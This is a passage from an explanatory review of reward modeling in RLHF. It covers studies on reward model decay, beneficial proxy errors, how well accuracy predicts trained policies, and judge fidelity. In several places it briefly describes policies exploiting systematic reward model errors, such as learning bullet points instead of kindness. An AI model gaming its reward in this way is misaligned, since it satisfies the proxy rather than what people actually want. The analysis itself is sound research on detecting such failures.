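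A reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that engineers fit the reward model to outputs from the starting policy. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, the best fit for those outputs usually isn't the best fit for later ones, and more data from the starting policy doesn't solve this.

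The decay appeared in a toy task where the policy chooses a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. As the policy changed, the reward model's ranking accuracy on the policy's choices fell quickly, and the true reward improved and then worsened. The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on those the current policy is more likely to produce than the starting policy was. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two outputs, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4.

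With Pythia-1B on summarization, three rounds of this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. This gain is weaker evidence for decaying accuracy than it looks. Ackermann and colleagues stabilised the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which pulls them all towards 1. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. They measured the fall in ranking accuracy only in the toy task.

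### Errors that help

Reward variance treats all differences in score alike. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the variance theory, ask instead which particular errors slow a policy down. They study a single prompt, again with exact gradients and tiny steps, and sort errors by their effect on the ground truth reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
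|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall there |
| An output gets the wrong score, but still one below the policy's average | Benign: the output loses probability anyway, unless it is the best one |
| A very rare output gets the wrong score | Benign: it has little influence on training |
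| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy doesn't stall there |

The proof that errors on rare outputs are benign covers only a limited amount of training. For longer training, it requires those outputs to be exponentially rarer at the start, so an error that is harmless early on may become harmful later.

The beneficial error is the surprising one. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a true reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts by writing the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is then −0.62. Training pushes the policy towards each output in proportion to the output's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best output and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore shifts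 quickly towards the mediocre output. Once it writes little else, the average reward is close to 0.8, the best output's reward is only about 0.2 above it, and progress nearly stops.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, only the best output gains probability, and the policy learns to produce it sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that learning about one output has no direct effect on another. When the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, learning to produce the mediocre one can help the policy find the best one.

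In this example, the helpful error lowers the reward variance from 0.54 to 0.04, so higher variance is not always better, even with the policy held fixed. The error also helps only in long training runs, because a policy stuck on the mediocre output already earns 0.8, while one trained with the error earns much less for a long time. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, the less accurate reward models had their advantage early.

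Shang and colleagues tested how rewarding mediocre outputs affects training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once (one example of an instruction is to start the response with a verb). One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. The experiments used GRPO, which normalizes scores within each prompt, so such normalization evidently doesn't prevent this kind of stalling.

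The pattern has exceptions. With some unequal pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly from partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The policy learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward until it happens to get everything right. Which reward contains the error is also debatable. Shang and colleagues treat full success as the only true goal, which makes partial credit a harmful error. For a user who values a half-right answer, the all-or-nothing reward would be the inaccurate one, and its success would be an example of a beneficial error.

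### Do these mechanisms explain the 2024 result?

Reward variance could have contributed to the results of Chen and colleagues, but the design of their relevance and factuality rewards limits its effect. The bonus and penalty are fixed, so the variance per sentence depends only on how often the reward model gives each one. For factuality, it is 0.25 if the model passes half the sentences, 0.16 if it passes 80% and 0.05 if it passes 95%. For variance to cause a large difference in training speed, the most accurate model would have to pass or fail nearly every sentence. Differences in the number of sentences per answer also add to the variance of the total reward, but this mostly affects what the policy learns about answer length.

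The completeness reward models may have compressed scores, but the most accurate of them was also trained the longest, so its scores would probably have the widest spread. Unless rescaling during PPO cancelled that difference, the variance theory would predict that this model gives the fastest start, which is the opposite of the paradox.

Training length is another difficulty. In the Pythia experiments, proxies beat the ground truth only for the first couple of epochs, when the policy had generated about two outputs per prompt. The 2024 runs used 80,000 episodes, or about 21 per training question. Models and learning rates differ too much for a direct comparison, but an early speed advantage could easily have faded by the end of the 2024 runs.

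Nothing in the paper suggests that the moderately accurate reward models marked down middling answers in particular, which they would have had to do for the pull of mediocre outputs to explain the result. All the relevance and factuality models also gave partial credit, since an answer with two good sentences out of three still earned a positive total.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure reward variance for each question under the starting policy. Doing so would take little compute, because it requires no further PPO training, only sampling several answers per question from each fine-tuned T5 model and scoring them with every saved reward model. If the reward models that trained the best policies also had the highest variance, the speed explanation would become much more plausible.

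## Comparisons across many reward models: how well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Several teams have compared larger sets of reward models by using each one to improve the same starting policy, then checking whether the more accurate ones gave better results. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well but those of training much less reliably, and the figures vary a lot between studies. None of these studies reports that results peak at moderate accuracy.

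Most of these comparisons report correlations. A correlation of 1 means results rise in step with accuracy, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means more accurate reward models tended to give worse results. A rank correlation compares only the order of the reward models by accuracy with their order by results.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) came close to a fair test of the 2024 result, because they lowered accuracy by flipping labels instead of cutting training short. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on about 105,000 pairs of outputs, with a different share of labels flipped for each. They used each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as proxies. This gives 90 pairings, though they all reuse the same ten reward models and their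 policies.

For each pairing, Wen and colleagues calculated:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average ground truth reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimized for the ground truth. If the ground truth reward starts at 2, and optimizing for the proxy raises it to 5 while optimizing for the ground truth raises it to 6, the ratio is 3/4. They call this the "normalised drop ratio", which is confusing because it measures the share of the possible gain that the policy keeps, so higher is better.

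The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for PPO, so more accurate reward models tended to give better policies. But reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different policies.

The PPO figure is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty in the main experiment, and when they later compared penalties using the same reward models, the correlation without a penalty was 0.13 lower, at 0.484. It rose to 0.669 with a coefficient of 0.05, but that rise is hard to interpret when two results for the same setting differ this much.

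### Why random noise can't produce a peak

Wen and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the proxy reward is the ground truth reward plus random noise:

r = r* + z

Both r* and z follow bell curves, and the noise z is independent of r*, so a high score usually reflects both a high r* and a high z. If the two have equal variances, an output that scores 2 points above the mean has an expected r* only 1 point above the mean. In this case, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly.

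They solved the general case numerically, but a standard result about normal distributions gives a short formula:

real share of the apparent gain = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½))

Here π is the number 3.14, not a policy. The formula gives these values:

| Ranking accuracy | Share of apparent gain that is real | Share of possible gain kept in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
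| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the ratio Wen and colleagues measured. It is higher than the middle column because noise inflates the apparent gain.

Both shares rise until accuracy is perfect, so more accuracy always helps in this model. A peak at moderate accuracy must have another cause, such as compressed scores or systematic errors that the policy can exploit.

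The experiments show signs of systematic errors. When the reward model trained without flipped labels served as the ground truth, increasing N in best-of-N selection hardly ever lowered the ground truth reward. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as the ground truth, that reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, even for pairings of similar accuracy, and independent noise can't cause such a fall.

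### Selection is easier to predict than training

The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its test has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model after supervised fine-tuning, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This is the most reliable figure in these studies because it is based on so many reward models.

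PPO with 17 reward models gave different results. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Those policies averaged about 60 on nine benchmarks, up from 54.1 for the starting policy. Malik and colleagues note that this agrees with *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that reward models of different accuracy did about equally well in PPO.

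The plateau may look flatter than it should because, for each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. This hides differences in training speed and any late decline.

Above the plateau, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu. Both come from the same base model, so even a difference in later fine-tuning was enough to cause these failures. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts.

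If you plotted all 17 results without knowing where the reward models came from, you might see policy quality rise, level off and then fall at the highest accuracies. The cause would be a mismatch between reward model and policy, though it would look like the accuracy paradox. Such a mismatch can't explain the peaks that Chen and colleagues reported, since they built all their reward models from Longformer.

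Teams usually stop training a reward model after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues also tested whether longer training does harm. Eight of the 18 best reward models they list from their own training were trained for two passes, and several that did well in PPO were trained for more than one. This is evidence against stopping early just to keep accuracy moderate.

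It makes sense that best-of-N results are easier to predict, since compressed scores can't affect them and the policy doesn't drift towards outputs that the reward model judges less accurately.

### Nine policies judged by people

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine public reward models, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and had people judge the resulting policies. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer drawn at random from its ranking the "rejected" one. DPO then makes the chosen answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. It trains on answers fixed in advance, whereas in PPO the policy keeps writing new ones.

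Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The team's blog post, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, gives the ranking accuracy of each reward model on hard prompts:

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
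| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| (starting policy) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The gap between the best and worst policies means that people would prefer the best one over the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The largest reward model ranked last, so greater size did not guarantee a better result.

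Ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when they used each reward model's scores in its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots overall predicted almost nothing about the quality of the policy it trained. Skywork-Gemma-27B matched the human ranking almost perfectly on hard prompts, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and trained one of the weakest policies. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated negatively with the votes. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned their reward models to that test.

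These results support accuracy as a predictor of the trained policy's performance, but nine reward models is a very small sample. The correlation for the hard prompts in the table is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Choosing the best of dozens of combinations of measure and category also makes a high correlation more likely.

The study's design also favors accuracy as a predictor. The accuracy test and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena, so the test closely matched how the policies would be judged. And because the DPO data depends only on how each reward model ranks the answers, scores that were close together couldn't slow training. Frick and colleagues warn that different qualities in a reward model may matter for PPO.

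### Ignoring errors that do no harm

If some errors don't hurt training, a test could stop counting them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a measure called harm-aware accuracy, based on the idea that training pushes a policy away from outputs that score below its average. For a pair of outputs, the reward model passes if:

r(worse output) < max{r(better output), r̄}

Here r̄ is the policy's average score for the prompt, which researchers estimate by sampling. Suppose the average is 0, the better output scores −2 and the worse one scores −1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training won't move the policy toward either output. If the worse output scores +1 instead, both measures count an error.

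Shang and colleagues tested this with 13 reward models and four small policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth and averaged three runs for each combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative.

With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so the result for any one policy is weak evidence. The improvement is more convincing because it appeared for most policies, and also with another dataset and another ground truth. Giving less weight to errors on outputs the policy rarely writes didn't help consistently, although the theory suggests such errors matter little.

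Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, also found weak relationships. On their test of how well reward models respect individual users' preferences, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both figures come from only six reward models, so neither is reliable.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an explanation before judging which of two answers is better. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that tests should check these explanations as well as the verdicts. In one of their examples, someone's presentation has gone badly, and the reward model correctly prefers a kind reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a model may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

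Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. When they trained the same policy with each judge, its reward rose in both cases, but its performance on other benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On one of the tests, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a faulty reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for Qwen3-14B.

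The fidelity score, an alternative to accuracy, is the share of pairs for which a judge gives both the right verdict and a sound reason. It correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

That contrast depends heavily on one judge. The published figures imply that the correlations cover seven judges, and recalculating them without RRM-32B gives:

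| Test | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still predicts the trained policy better than accuracy does, but accuracy no longer looks useless. RRM-32B matters, though, because developers need to catch a reward model that passes the usual tests and then ruins the policy.

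Lai and colleagues proposed the fidelity score and trained two of the seven judges to do well on it. They also used one model, Gemini-3-Pro, both to prepare the reference explanations and to grade the judges against them. Other teams would need to test the score on judges that weren't trained for it.

In one comparison from the experiment, a more accurate judge trained a slightly worse policy. Training the 8-billion-parameter judge only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2% and didn't lower it on the other two tests. But the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6, a difference small enough to be chance.

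### Should the test use the policy's own outputs?

Razin and colleagues argue for measuring accuracy on-policy because it was a better guide than off-policy accuracy in their experiments, though often still a weak one. Wen and colleagues concluded that using the policy's own outputs may be unnecessary. They rebuilt their test with outputs from each of four models, including the policy they were optimizing. For PPO, the policy's own outputs gave the highest rank correlation, 0.648, against 0.527 to 0.603 for the other models' outputs. For best-of-N, the policy's own outputs gave the lowest, 0.644 against 0.680 to 0.703. All these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the PPO results.

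How each team made its reward models helps explain why the two findings differ. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on all kinds of output, so almost any test will identify the worse ones. When reward models instead learn from different outputs, as in the Pythia experiments, an off-policy test can give the wrong one a higher score. Public reward models are trained on different data, so they probably resemble the second case more closely.

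The prompts used to measure accuracy also affect how well it predicts the trained policy's performance. Wen and colleagues found that rewording more of the test prompts steadily weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on examples from the policy's training set predicted performance much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

### Choosing a reward model

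For best-of-N sampling, a high score on a broad, recent benchmark is a good reason to choose a reward model, especially if it does well on the kind of task you care about. For training, benchmarks are more useful for ruling out weak candidates than for picking the best one. A lead of a few points near the top may not help, and a poor match between the reward model and the policy can easily outweigh it.

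Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model. In practice, that means training a reward model from the same starting model as the policy, on similar prompts. There is no good reason to make the reward model less accurate on purpose. A second pass through the data is worth trying if it improves accuracy.

The next step is to test the candidates on prompts from the planned training run, using several of the policy's answers to each prompt. People or a trusted judge can label the better answers. For PPO, Wen and colleagues found that the most informative pairs matched a very good answer with a middling one, so a test full of obviously bad answers isn't much use. A developer should look at the weakest category as well as the average, and check whether the scores for answers to the same prompt differ enough to give the policy a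 clear signal. If the judge explains its verdicts, a sample of the explanations is worth reading.

Even careful tests can miss a reward model like RRM-32B, so the last few candidates are worth testing in short training runs with the intended algorithm. Repeating each run with a few random seeds helps separate real differences from luck. The policy's reward will probably rise in every run, so people or a judge that played no part in the reward need to check the answers at several points during training.
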